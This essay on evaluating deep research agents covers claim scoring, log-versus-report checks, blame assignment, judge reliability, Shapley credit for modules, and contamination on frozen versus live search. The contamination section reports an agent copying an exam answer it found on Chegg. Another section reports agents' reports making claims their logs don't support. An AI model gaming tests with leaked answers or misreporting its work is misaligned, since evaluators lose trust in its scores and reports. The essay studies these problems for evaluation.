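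One task is to identify a commercial flight that made an unusually high number of failed landing attempts before it landed safely, and to give the time, runway and landing aids for each attempt. The flight is the main claim and the details are subclaims. An agent that names the wrong flight gets no credit for the main claim. It also gets none if it names the right flight but gets every detail wrong, which makes it harder to earn credit with a lucky guess. The benchmark calculates precision and recall from these scores and combines them as F1. OpenAI's deep research system had the highest average F1, at 0.55.

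Scoring claims prevents fluent prose from hiding missing findings. It doesn't separate planning from the search tool or from reasoning about sources, because the systems still search the live web and only their output is scored. To examine an earlier step, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared the systems' queries with the smallest set needed for each task. In a conference presentation, they reported that OpenAI's system covered 66.0% of the needed queries, Perplexity's 52.0% and Google's Gemini 46.8%.

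They conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck, but their own figures suggest that making the right queries mattered more than making many. The open-source system DeepResearcher covered 53.4% of the necessary queries with about 10 queries per task, while Gemini covered a smaller share with about 63. The measure also assumes that the queries labeled necessary really are, so an agent that finds the same facts another way may lose credit.

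### Comparing the log with the report

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the company MiroMind, compares an agent's process with its report. A judge model breaks the log into steps, extracts the main findings and compares them with those in the report, in both directions. A low process-to-report score means that the agent left out things it had found, and a low report-to-process score means that the report contains conclusions that the log doesn't support.

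On the 70 text-only tasks, every system scored lower on report-to-process, which measures whether the log supports what the report says, than on carrying its findings into the report. The best system, MiroThinker-H1, scored 63.3 and 87.0, and ByteDance's Doubao scored 36.8 and 65.7. The unsupported content could be invented, but it could also come from parametric knowledge or unrecorded reasoning. A commercial product that shows only a summary of its work would score badly here even if its report were sound.

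The comparison is most useful for a system like Qwen-3.5-Plus. It scored 70.2 for the quality of its research process, close to the highest score of 72.0, but had the lowest process-to-report score of the 13 systems (59.6). Its reports were also among the weakest. This suggests that its developers should examine its report writing before changing its search process.

*MiroEval* also reports a correlation of 0.88 between the process score and the quality of the final output, and calls process quality a reliable predictor. Part of this correlation arises because the process score includes the comparison with the report. Using the published scores for the text-only tasks, I get a correlation of 0.86 with the full process score and 0.78 without that comparison. The correlation is still strong, but it comes from 13 systems, including three of MiroMind's own, one of which ranked first. It also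 doesn't show that a single system's better logs go with its better reports.

### Deciding which step to blame

Many of these diagnoses depend on the threshold for how much evidence an agent must retrieve. In the run about the Taj-ul-Masajid, three of the four evidence pages appeared in the results, and *Search, Inspect, Fetch* counts this as successful retrieval. The same run would be a retrieval failure under a rule that required all four, and WebDetective requires every link in the chain. For the street-tree review, an agent that retrieved seven of ten papers and wrote a poor review would have a writing problem at a threshold of 60% and a search problem at 80%. Testers can partly address this by following each fact separately, as *DRBench Pro* does, or by showing how the result changes with the threshold.

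Early errors can also cause later ones. Suppose an agent reads a satellite study of hot asphalt, mistakes it for a study of air temperature and drops its plan to search for air measurements. Its later queries all concern surface temperature, and its review reaches the wrong conclusion. The misreading, the change of plan, the missing searches and the conclusion are all errors, but correcting the misreading might have prevented the rest.

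Researchers settle such cases by convention. For *SGR-Bench* (2026), people read 176 runs and labelled each failed one with the earliest cause from which the agent could not recover. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells its judge to choose the earlier step if a later one only repeats or amplifies the mistake. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several steps to be blamed for one failure, provided the agent never corrected them. Rules that favour early steps will tend to place a larger share of faults in planning and search, and a smaller share in writing, than rules that count every error. A statement such as "most failures are planning failures" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

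*TRAJDEBUG* also examines whether the run could have succeeded without the error. A judge that only reads the log has to guess, but a tester can check by correcting the step and letting the agent continue from there. The tester should repeat this several times, since the agent may also succeed by chance. These reruns take more resources than reading a log, but they provide experimental evidence about the cause.

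The same approach helps check the agent's written reasoning, which may not show what produced its answer. The 13 correct answers that GPT-5 gave without sufficient knowledge may have come from guesses, remembered answers or a route the evaluation missed. An agent may also cite a page for a claim it would have made without reading it. If a tester changes a figure on that page and reruns the final step, and the report still gives the old figure, that figure probably didn't come from the page.

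### How well judges detect planted faults

People can't read thousands of long logs, so LLM judges do much of this work. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview of research on agent failures, even leading models did badly at identifying the failed step on Who&When, a benchmark for this task. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels as costly and often ambiguous, so they are an imperfect standard too.

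*Time to REFLECT* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by planting the faults. The researchers took runs and reports from research agents and had a language model insert one fault into each, such as a query that omits a required date range or a citation to a source that doesn't support the claim. Two people checked that the fault was present in the edited version and absent from the original. The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, 132 with faults in tool use and 200 with faults in the final report.

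Each judge scored the two versions separately and passed if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best pass rates were 45.7% for reasoning (gpt-oss-120B), 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports (both GPT-5.3-Codex). Claude Opus 4.7 reached 19.3%, 53.0% and 35.0%.

In these figures, a tie counts as a miss. Qwen3-32B passed none of the 140 reasoning pairs, most likely because it usually gave both versions the same score. A judge may notice a small fault in a long run and still give the run four out of five. But a judge whose scores varied at random and never tied would pass about half of the pairs without detecting any faults. *Time to REFLECT* would be easier to interpret if its main results separated ties from cases where the judge preferred the faulty version.

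Some faults were much easier to detect than others. GPT-5.4 passed 10 of the 11 pairs in which the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but only 37% of those with a wrong citation or a fact that no source supported. This is a serious weakness when tracing faults in research agents, because a judge has to compare claims with sources to decide whether the agent misread its evidence.

Judges did better when they saw the run up to a certain point and scored only the next step. With the same kind of detailed scoring, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. But in this test the judge is given the edited step, whereas in a real log nobody knows where the fault is. The judge would have to score every step, and even with a low rate of false alarms it could wrongly flag several steps in a run of a hundred.

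Planting a fault also changes only one step and leaves the others as they were, so a corrupted query may still be followed by results for the original one. REFLECT therefore tests whether a judge notices a local fault. That task is easier to define than tracing a bad conclusion back to a misreading 40 steps earlier, and REFLECT's results don't show how well judges would do at the harder task.

*DRBench Pro*'s judge agreed well with people when it checked whether a report stated a particular fact. REFLECT's judges had to give a whole run or report a few general scores, and they often missed the fault. The two studies measure different things, but their results suggest that a tester would probably learn more about where the street-tree agent went wrong by checking whether each key finding appears in the search results, the opened pages, the notes and the review than by asking a judge which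 step failed.

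## Dividing the credit when modules affect one another

A developer who has traced an agent's failures to one step will usually replace the part responsible and measure how much the score rises. The gain depends on the rest of the agent, so a retriever can only be scored in combination with a particular model. On BrowseComp-Plus, with the same questions and documents, switching from BM25 to an embedding retriever raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 22.4 points but Search-R1-32B's by only 6.5.

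### Interaction between a model and a retriever

Four results from Chen and colleagues are enough to work through the arithmetic.

| Model | BM25 (%) | Embedding retriever (%) | Gain from the retriever (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 20.84 |
| o3 | 49.28 | 63.49 | 14.21 |
| Gain from the model (points) | 34.70 | 28.07 | |

Upgrading both parts raises accuracy from 14.58% to 63.49%, a gain of 48.91 points. If the upgrades had the same effect together as separately, the gain would be 34.70 + 20.84 = 55.54 points. The difference is the interaction:

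interaction = 63.49 − 49.28 − 35.42 + 14.58 = −6.63

A negative interaction means that the upgrades overlap. With BM25, o3 searched much more often than GPT-4.1, so its extra searches probably found some of the evidence that a better retriever would have ranked near the top. The size of the overlap is uncertain because 6.63 points is only about twice the standard error for four independent runs of 830 questions.

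### Splitting the gain with the Shapley value

How much of the 48.91 points each upgrade gets credit for depends on which is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Counting the model first credits it with 34.70 points and the retriever with the remaining 14.21. Counting the retriever first credits it with 20.84 points and the model with 28.07.

The Shapley value, which comes from the branch of game theory that studies how to share a joint payoff, avoids the choice. It is a module's average contribution over all orders of adding the modules:

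model = (34.70 + 28.07) / 2 = 31.385

retriever = (20.84 + 14.21) / 2 = 17.525

After rounding, the model is credited with 31.39 points and the retriever with 17.53. The unrounded values add up to exactly 48.91, because Shapley values always add up to the total gain. The formula splits the interaction equally between the two upgrades, subtracting about 3.3 points from what each achieves alone.

With more modules, the formula is

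value of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of modules and the sum runs over every set S of modules that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the agent's score when the modules in S are new and the others are still the baseline versions. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i.

How the credit divides depends heavily on the baseline. If the developer starts from Qwen3-32B instead of GPT-4.1, the first row of the table becomes 3.49% and 10.36%. The upgraded agent is still o3 with the embedding retriever, but the total gain is 60.00 points, with 49.46 credited to the model and 10.54 to the retriever. The retriever's share halves from 36% to 18%, although the retriever itself is unchanged.

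The interaction also changes sign, to +7.34, so the upgrades now appear to reinforce each other when scores are compared in percentage points. When they are compared in odds, the embedding retriever helps o3 least, whichever baseline the developer chooses. It multiplies o3's odds by 1.8, and those of GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B by 3.2 each. A claim that two modules reinforce each other therefore means little without the baseline and the scale, and it's better to publish all four scores than the Shapley values alone.

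### Planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to agents with four modules. A planning module breaks the task into steps, a reasoning module uses the latest observation to suggest the next move, an action module issues the command, and a reflection module checks for mistakes. Each module is a language model with its own prompt.

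In the baseline agent, the small model Llama3-8B fills all four roles. The researchers put each of nine other models into every combination of roles, from none to all four, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations per model. The table gives the resulting values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the seven kinds of task.

| Task | Planning (points) | Reasoning (points) | Action (points) | Reflection (points) | Total gain (points) |
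|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | 3.8 | 13.1 | 44.2 | 4.2 | 65.4 |
| Operating-system commands | 7.8 | 45.8 | 7.1 | −0.8 | 59.8 |
| Online shopping | −0.4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.9 | 6.2 |

The same model gets most of its credit for the action module in maths and for the reasoning module in operating-system tasks. The planning module gets little credit in any of the tasks, but this doesn't mean that planning is unimportant, because the reasoning module helps choose each next move, which would count as planning in a research agent. The planning value therefore mostly reflects the quality of the written plan.

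The value of that plan also depends on which model carries it out. On algebra problems, the all-Llama agent solved 21.6%. Replacing only its planner with Claude lowered this to 18.4%, a drop of 3.2 points that Yang and colleagues describe as an improvement. With Claude as both planner and action module, the agent solved 63.2%, and with Claude also doing the reasoning, it solved 78.0%. A tester who had replaced only the planner might have concluded that Claude plans worse than Llama3-8B.

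The researchers also built agents by combining the highest-value modules from different models. These agents matched or beat the best single model on six of the seven kinds of task. The exception was maths, where the combined agent scored 83.8% and Qwen2.5-32B in all four roles scored 86.6%. The values came from tests in which each model worked with itself or with Llama3-8B, so they don't measure how well one company's planner works with another company's action module.

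To check whether the Shapley values reflect module quality, the researchers split agents' runs on 238 algebra problems they had solved into 2,180 single steps. OpenAI's o1-mini graded how well each model responded at each step. The models' grades correlated with their Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action. Reflection had too little data to include.

These correlations are high, but they come from a handful of models on one kind of problem, and a generally stronger model would probably do better on both measures. Using only successful runs also leaves out the cases a developer most wants to understand, where a bad plan ruined the result.

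In a second check, the researchers tested the choice of baseline by replacing Llama3-8B with GPT-3.5 Turbo on a robot cooperation task and counting how many pairs of models stayed in the same order. The rate was 92% for reasoning, 86% for action, 72% for planning and 58% for reflection. Unrelated rankings would agree on about half of the pairs. The researchers report an overall rate of 85.18%, but these four figures average 77.1%. For planning, more than a quarter of the pairs changed order when a different weak model filled the other roles.

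None of the tasks is deep research. They also include travel planning, flight booking and formal proofs. Shopping is the closest, because the agent must search a catalogue and refine its queries, but the task ends with a purchase rather than a conclusion drawn from several sources. The maths agents also had a search engine, but its collection held only 200 entries. The researchers never replaced the search tool, so their results can't be used to judge how much credit to give the retriever in a research agent.

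### A search budget that reverses the ranking

OpenRouter sells access to other companies' models and search engines. Its page *BrowseComp* (2026) lists scores for many combinations of model, engine and search budget.

| Search engine | Maximum turns | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Claude Opus 5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 1 | 46.3 | 35.8 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Perplexity | 25 | 82.4 | 89.0 |
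| Exa | 1 | 46.7 | 29.4 |
| Exa | 5 | 60.1 | 52.5 |
| Exa | 25 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Parallel | 1 | 43.7 | 30.8 |
| Parallel | 5 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| Parallel | 25 | 77.9 | 86.3 |

With Perplexity's search, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 10.5 points at one turn but trails by 6.6 points at 25 turns. With Exa and Parallel, which model leads also depends on the number of turns. At five turns, Sol leads with both of those engines, while the two models score almost the same with Perplexity.

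A Shapley value would hide this reversal. Going from Sol with one turn to Opus with 25 turns, both with Perplexity, gains 42.7 points. The Shapley method credits 44.65 points to the larger budget and −1.95 to the change of model, which is the average of a 10.5-point loss and a 6.6-point gain. The choice of model matters considerably at both budgets, but someone who saw only the −1.95 might think it hardly matters.

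The order of the search engines also depends partly on the model. Perplexity comes first with both Opus and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at all three budgets, but second place changes. At every budget, Parallel beats Exa with Opus but loses to it with Luna, where the gap is 12.4 points at 25 turns.

At 25 turns with Perplexity, Opus answered 573 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions and Sol answered 632, and one set may have been easier. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in their scores, since OpenRouter gives a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3% for Opus, and the same kind of calculation gives about 79% to 85% for Sol. The lead at one turn is harder to assess without question counts, though it appears with all three engines.

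The one-turn scores also don't measure query-writing alone. OpenRouter gives no credit for a missing or refused answer, so a model loses points if it won't guess after a single turn. With Perplexity, Sol took 2.1 minutes per question at one turn, compared with 48 seconds for Opus, so it may have reasoned for longer. It may also have already known more of the answers. In closed-book tests, other models have answered a substantial share of BrowseComp from stored knowledge, although OpenRouter says that the model doesn't need any.

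Models in these runs can read only the excerpts that the search engine returns, not full pages. The engine's choice of excerpts therefore matters more than it would in a normal agent, and a model that is good at reading long documents gains no advantage. OpenRouter also has a commercial interest, since it tests settings that its customers can buy, and larger budgets cost more. With Opus and Perplexity, a question costs $0.14 at one turn and $0.99 at 25. The company has less obvious reason to favour either model.

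A full Shapley study of a research agent would be expensive at those prices. Four agent roles and a retriever make 32 combinations. Running each on 830 questions at $0.99 a question would cost about $26,000, and more if the tester repeated the runs to reduce the effect of chance.

### A retriever that reads the agent's reasoning

Developers can also build one module to suit another. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever that reads both the search query and the reasoning an agent writes before it. In one run, the agent searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", which an ordinary retriever treated as a query about video game studios. The agent's reasoning made clear that it was looking for a musician, that the award in the question was a Grammy, and that the genre was probably progressive house.

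The training data came from runs by one agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch. For each of its queries, a language model given the question's final answer ranked the candidate documents. The retriever learned to score the top document above the bottom seven. The researchers then tested it on BrowseComp-Plus with Tongyi-DeepResearch and two agents not used in the training, and separately measured the effects of reading the reasoning and of training.

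| Agent | Ordinary retriever (%) | Reads reasoning, no training (%) | Trained, query only (%) | Trained, reads reasoning (%) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 48.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47.6 | 51.3 | 59.2 | 67.0 | 4.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 6.8 |

Letting the retriever read the agent's reasoning adds 6.9 points for Tongyi-DeepResearch, whether or not the retriever is trained. For GLM-4.7, it adds 0.4 points with an untrained retriever and 7.2 with a trained one. Someone who tested the idea only on GLM-4.7 with an untrained retriever would probably have abandoned it.

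The finished retriever doesn't seem narrowly fitted to the agent that produced its training data. It improved gpt-oss-120B by 19.4 points, Tongyi-DeepResearch by 17.6 and GLM-4.7 by 14.2. The agents' ranking changed, with GLM-4.7 going from first to last, but gaps of two or three points are too small to conclude much from.

AgentIR makes it harder to judge queries on their own because its retriever reads the agent's latest reasoning along with each query. A vague query that would be a mistake with an ordinary search engine may work well here if the reasoning before it is informative. The agent therefore contributes partly by keeping that reasoning clean. Adding the agent's earlier reasoning brought no further improvement, and the researchers suggest that the latest reasoning already repeats what the agent has confirmed and omits its failed guesses. A tester can't use this retriever with a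 commercial model whose developer hides its reasoning.

### Searching the files directly

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the retriever and let agents search the BrowseComp-Plus files with terminal commands. The most important is grep, which finds every line containing a given word or pattern. An agent can combine two such searches, look at a few lines around a match, or write a short script.

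Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with an embedding retriever and 80.0% with terminal tools, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. But the terminal agent ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent software, which has its own prompts and way of managing a long context. The 11-point gain therefore combines the effects of changing the search interface and changing the scaffold.

On 100 questions, the small model GPT-5.4 nano scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the embedding retriever, 61% when it could only read files and use grep, and 73% with the full set of commands. The terminal agents in these tests used a simpler scaffold. The restricted terminal agent made about as many tool calls as the agents with retrievers, so more searching doesn't explain its 16-point lead over the embedding retriever. Some of the lead may come from reading more than the opening of each document, which also raised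 scores in earlier experiments with ordinary retrievers.

A tester who graded planning by evidence recall would have ranked the more successful agent lower. The agent with the full set of commands answered far more questions correctly than the agent with the embedding retriever, but it found an average of only 28.0% of the documents that contain the answer, compared with 56.7% for the other agent. It found at least one such document for 70% of the questions, close to the other agent's 74%, and Li and colleagues argue that it then made better use of what it found.

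The advantage of terminal tools depends on the size of the corpus. Doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents lowered Sonnet's accuracy on a sample of 100 questions by 13.6 points and raised its tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 per question. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. Common words match too many lines in a large collection, so an interface that does best on BrowseComp-Plus could easily do worse than others on a collection the size of a research library.

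Li and colleagues attribute the gains to finer control over what the agent sees. Familiarity could also contribute, since developers train current models heavily on programming, where grep and file reading are common. These models may have had much less practice with a benchmark's custom search function.

### Ability or unfamiliarity

In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for one specific scaffold, in which it finds evidence and leaves the answer to another model. It searches in up to five rounds, and at the end of each round it must choose which extracts to save, because the scaffold discards the rest. The model must search at least five times before it can start a new round, and it can't search once it has filled 75% of the round's context.

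Across seven tests, the trained model's final lists of ten extracts contained 56.0% of the evidence on average, compared with 41.5% for the same model before training and 54.0% for the much larger GLM-5.1. All three ran in the T-Search scaffold, but only the trained model had been trained in it. Its 14.4-point improvement may come partly from learning to search and partly from learning when to save evidence and how to follow the scaffold's rules. Tsymboi and colleagues write that "the harness is part of the model" and warn that quality may change in a different scaffold. Running the model from before and after training in a plain search loop would help show how much of the improvement is general.

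Their comparison with other trained agents has the opposite problem. Those agents ran in adapted versions of their own scaffolds, sometimes without their usual tools. Tongyi-DeepResearch, for instance, couldn't run Python, search academic literature or parse files. Most of these agents were also scored on everything they retrieved, while T-Search was scored only on the ten extracts it selected, so the scores can't be used to rank T-Search against them.

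Even a small mismatch in format can lower a score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company StepFun, says that small, under-trained models required to use JSON, a format with strict rules for quotation marks and brackets, often produced tool calls that software couldn't read. StepFun chose XML, which is less strict. A tester who required JSON might record such a failure as a failed search, even if the query was good.

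StepFun also trained its model in many programming scaffolds, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code, so that it wouldn't overfit to one. This should make the model easier to test fairly in a new programming scaffold, but it doesn't guarantee the same for research. For its research training, StepFun discarded runs that departed from a preset plan. A model trained this way might do well in a scaffold that supplies a fixed plan and badly in one that requires the agent to keep revising its plan.

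However, a model doesn't always do best in its own scaffold, as Vuong and colleagues found with Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B. The AgentIR results also show that a new tool can help agents without any practice, although only the ranking had changed in that case, and the agents still sent a query and received five excerpts. Unfamiliarity is a bigger concern when the agent has to learn new commands, save its own notes or work in rounds.

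An agent's training can still affect its score when only the retriever changes. Chen and colleagues leave open how well an agent trained with BM25 would adapt to an embedding retriever. If its score fell after the switch, the cause could be a habit learned with BM25 that a few examples would correct.

A tester can check for this by giving the agent a short guide to the new tool, with examples of good queries, and running it again. If the score recovers, the first result mostly reflected the agent's unfamiliarity with the tool. Counting rejected tool calls also helps, and T-Search's scaffold already records which rule each rejected action broke. For two models with different home scaffolds, the most informative design is to run both models in both scaffolds and calculate the interaction, as with o3 and GPT-4.1.

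Which score matters depends on what the tester plans to do with the model. A hospital library that wants to connect a model to its own catalogue needs the score without practice, which measures how well the model works with a tool it has never seen. A company that intends to train the model on its own search tool should care more about the score after some practice, and would be wrong to reject a model because it misused the commands at first.

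## Whether controlled results carry over to live search

A frozen search tool makes runs comparable, whereas commercial search services, as Chen and colleagues point out, are opaque and change over time. But people mostly use deep research agents on the live web, where pages disappear and some sites block automated visitors or return garbled text. An agent that does well on a frozen corpus hasn't had to recover from these problems. The live web also complicates testing because it can contain the test's questions and answers.

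### Test answers on the live web

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds material from a test while taking it. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it on 6,803 questions from six public benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice medical exams. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch because its searches and page visits are fully visible. In one run, the agent found the exam question and its answer on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and gave that answer.

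The mildest of the three levels of leakage is benchmark metadata leakage, in which a search returns an address connected with the test, such as a dataset page on Hugging Face. Software detects it by matching addresses against a list of patterns. In question-context leakage, the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or source passage but not the answer. Software detects this by finding the longest unbroken stretch of text that the page shares with the question and dividing its length by the question's length. In explicit answer leakage, the page contains both the question and the correct answer. An LLM judge identifies these cases and must not count a similar practice question about a different patient. When checked against human labels on part of one benchmark, the judge found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

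The table gives the share of questions affected at each level. The metadata column includes the questions in the next two columns, and the last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Metadata (%) | Question without answer (%) | Answer (%) | Score on all questions (%) | Score without leaked-answer questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 31.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
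| MMLU, medical | 29.8 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 94.9 | 94.6 |
| MedMCQA | 74.5 | 5.5 | 24.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 48.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 23.3 |
| Medbullets | 31.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

The metadata figures are probably too high. The list of patterns includes general words such as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test could count as a leak.

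Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This matches the HLE results, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions with no metadata leakage. But a four-point difference on 149 questions is about six questions, and the judge found leaked answers for only three. The questions with and without metadata leakage may simply differ in difficulty. On MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on the questions with metadata leakage.

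A more direct estimate leaves out the questions with leaked answers, which lowers the score by less than two points on five of the benchmarks and by about 2.5 points on MedMCQA. The effect on MedMCQA could be larger if the leaked questions were harder than the rest. If the agent would have answered only 72.5% of them correctly without the leaks, matching its accuracy on all the questions with search switched off, the leaks would have added about 5.4 points. That is a little over a third of the 14.9 points that the agent gained from search.

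Leaks can also be common without raising a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% without search and 99% with it. Step Deep Research visited such pages for 9% of questions, and Valyu, an agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, did so for 0%.

Valyu had a high leakage rate on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts. The paper gives the rate as 78% in one place and 65 out of 100 in another. Some of these cases are hard to call cheating, because a good research agent asked what a study found should look for that study. Testers have to block the source if they want to measure reasoning, but probably shouldn't if they want to measure research.

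### What a frozen corpus leaves in place

Freezing the corpus prevents an agent from finding anything published later. A web snapshot from 2022 can't contain leaked answers to a benchmark written in 2025. A more recent snapshot might, but the tester can look for them once and remove them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues exclude a question from CMASS if a single document in the corpus contains both the question and its answer, or every fact needed to work out the answer.

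None of this affects what the model learned in training. In CMASS, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89.7% on HotpotQA, an older benchmark, without a search tool and 94.6% with one. On DeepSearchQA, which often asks for a complete list, it scored 70.4% without search and 90.1% with it. The researchers edited more than half of the DeepSearchQA questions, so Sol was not just matching memorised wording. But they changed the answers to only six of the 71, so a memorised answer would usually still have been correct.

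Asking about recent events, as LiveBrowseComp does, reduces this problem. But a corpus frozen before the events can't contain the evidence, so each new set of questions needs a new snapshot.

### The same agents on frozen and live search

The best evidence comes from running the same agents on stored web pages and on the live web. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Research Bench* (a different benchmark from DeepResearch Bench), using 89 research tasks, many of them based on work for clients of their company, FutureSearch. They stored thousands of web pages for each task and built a search tool, RetroSearch, that returns only those pages. Agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as the same agents on the live web.

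RetroSearch is only partly frozen, though. It sends each query to a live Google search service, removes any results it has no copy of, and writes new extracts for the rest. The pages stay the same, but their ranking can change from day to day. The researchers collected all their data within two months, so their finding supports using stored pages in place of the live web in the short term. Over a longer period, the store will lack more of Google's results, and the agents will probably see shorter lists.

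Ning and colleagues froze the ranking too. They ran five systems on 1,000 questions, first with each system's usual commercial search service and then with the researchers' own search of a 2022 web snapshot. The table gives the share of the relevant pages' key points that the systems' answers covered.

| System | Commercial search (%) | Frozen snapshot (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
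| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | +4.1 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | +2.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | +9.9 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | +1.0 |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.6 |

The systems rank in almost the same order on the snapshot as with commercial search, but this is a fairly easy test because their scores range from about 5% to more than 60%. The two systems that nearly tied when using commercial search were 7.6 points apart on the snapshot. OpenDeepSearch may have had a weaker commercial service. If so, the snapshot compares the systems themselves more fairly, while the commercial result is closer to what a user would get.

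Most systems also did better on the snapshot than with live search, perhaps because the key points are based on a record of clicked pages tied to the same web collection.

Results for individual questions were much less stable than the averages. Citations were especially unstable, since a change in the retrieved pages can alter both a report's claims and the support for them. A frozen test may therefore identify the better of two very different systems, but it poorly predicts which questions a system will get wrong on the live web.

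When the questions differ between frozen and live search, testing the same agents in both isn't enough to show whether results carry over. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), for example, uses BrowseComp-Plus for frozen search and other benchmarks for live search, so a difference in scores could come from the search setting or the questions.

### Training on a snapshot and searching the live web

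Skills learned on a frozen snapshot can carry over to live search. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training*, Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models on synthetic questions, using the same 2022 snapshot as Ning and colleagues. They then tested the models with live Google results on seven question-answering benchmarks.

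After training, the average score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 43.9% to 66.0%, and that of the 4-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 71.3%. All four scores come from live search, so the gains can't come from testing on the training corpus. The study has no matching scores on the frozen snapshot, so it doesn't show whether a frozen test would have ranked the models the same way. The seven benchmarks also ask fairly short factual questions. On WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites, the smaller model scored slightly below an earlier model of the same size (35.4% compared with 37.2%).

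By contrast, the earlier *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that 7-billion-parameter agents consistently did worse when trained on static or simulated web data instead of the live web. But those agents came from different research groups and differed in more than their search tools. In the comparison by Coelho and colleagues, their 1.7-billion-parameter model almost matched ASearcher, a live-trained 7-billion-parameter model that scored 66.3%. Training on a frozen snapshot evidently doesn't have to make an agent weak at live search, although the choice of snapshot and questions may matter a lot.

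### BrowseComp-Plus questions in 553 million documents

A larger corpus that wasn't built around the questions, such as ClimbMix, is closer to the live web. Vuong and colleagues ran all three of their models and scaffolds on the 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions in the early version of CMASS. The table gives accuracy on ClimbMix, with the original benchmark scores in brackets.

| Model | Tongyi DeepResearch scaffold (%) | OpenResearcher scaffold (%) | CORE scaffold (%) |
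|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.9 (84.7) | 56.1 (91.5) | 68.4 (94.9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3 (77.7) | 22.8 (80.7) | 35.1 (87.1) |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 24.6 (65.7) | 31.6 (79.9) | 45.6 (80.1) |

On ClimbMix, GPT-5.4 remained the best model in every scaffold, and CORE remained the best scaffold for every model. The lower rankings were less stable. Qwen3.8-27B beat Tongyi's model in all three scaffolds on the original corpus but lost to it in two of them on ClimbMix. Qwen3.8-27B also did better in the Tongyi scaffold than in OpenResearcher on ClimbMix, reversing the original result.

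The order held in 15 of the 18 comparisons between two models in the same scaffold or two scaffolds with the same model. It reversed in the other three, where the original lead was seven points or less. Small leads on BrowseComp-Plus are therefore weak evidence about which agent would do better on a larger corpus. Some of the reversals may be chance, though. With CORE, for example, Tongyi's model beat Qwen by only six questions out of 57.

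The models' search habits could also explain the change. In the CORE scaffold, Tongyi's model searched about 32 times per ClimbMix question, compared with 12 for Qwen. Searching more often probably helps more when the evidence is harder to find, and finding it seems to be the main difficulty at this scale. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol the relevant documents for the 34 questions it had missed across the four CMASS datasets, it answered 32 correctly.

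The effect of the corpus is hard to separate from that of the questions, because the 57 questions are a selection and may differ from the rest of the benchmark. Running the same 57 on the original corpus would give a cleaner comparison. ClimbMix is still a fixed collection with no blocked pages or changing results, and Vuong and colleagues leave live search to future work.

### What each design demands

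The designs differ as much in what they require from a tester as in what they measure.

| Design | Annotation | Search fees | Access needed | Reason to renew the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Answers | None | A way to switch search off | Few, because a rising score shows when other tests need renewal |
| Documents supplied | Answers and evidence | None | A model that accepts long inputs | Models can answer without the documents |
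| Frozen corpus | Answers; evidence for recall scores | None, but the index needs a server | A model that can use an outside search tool | Models learn the answers |
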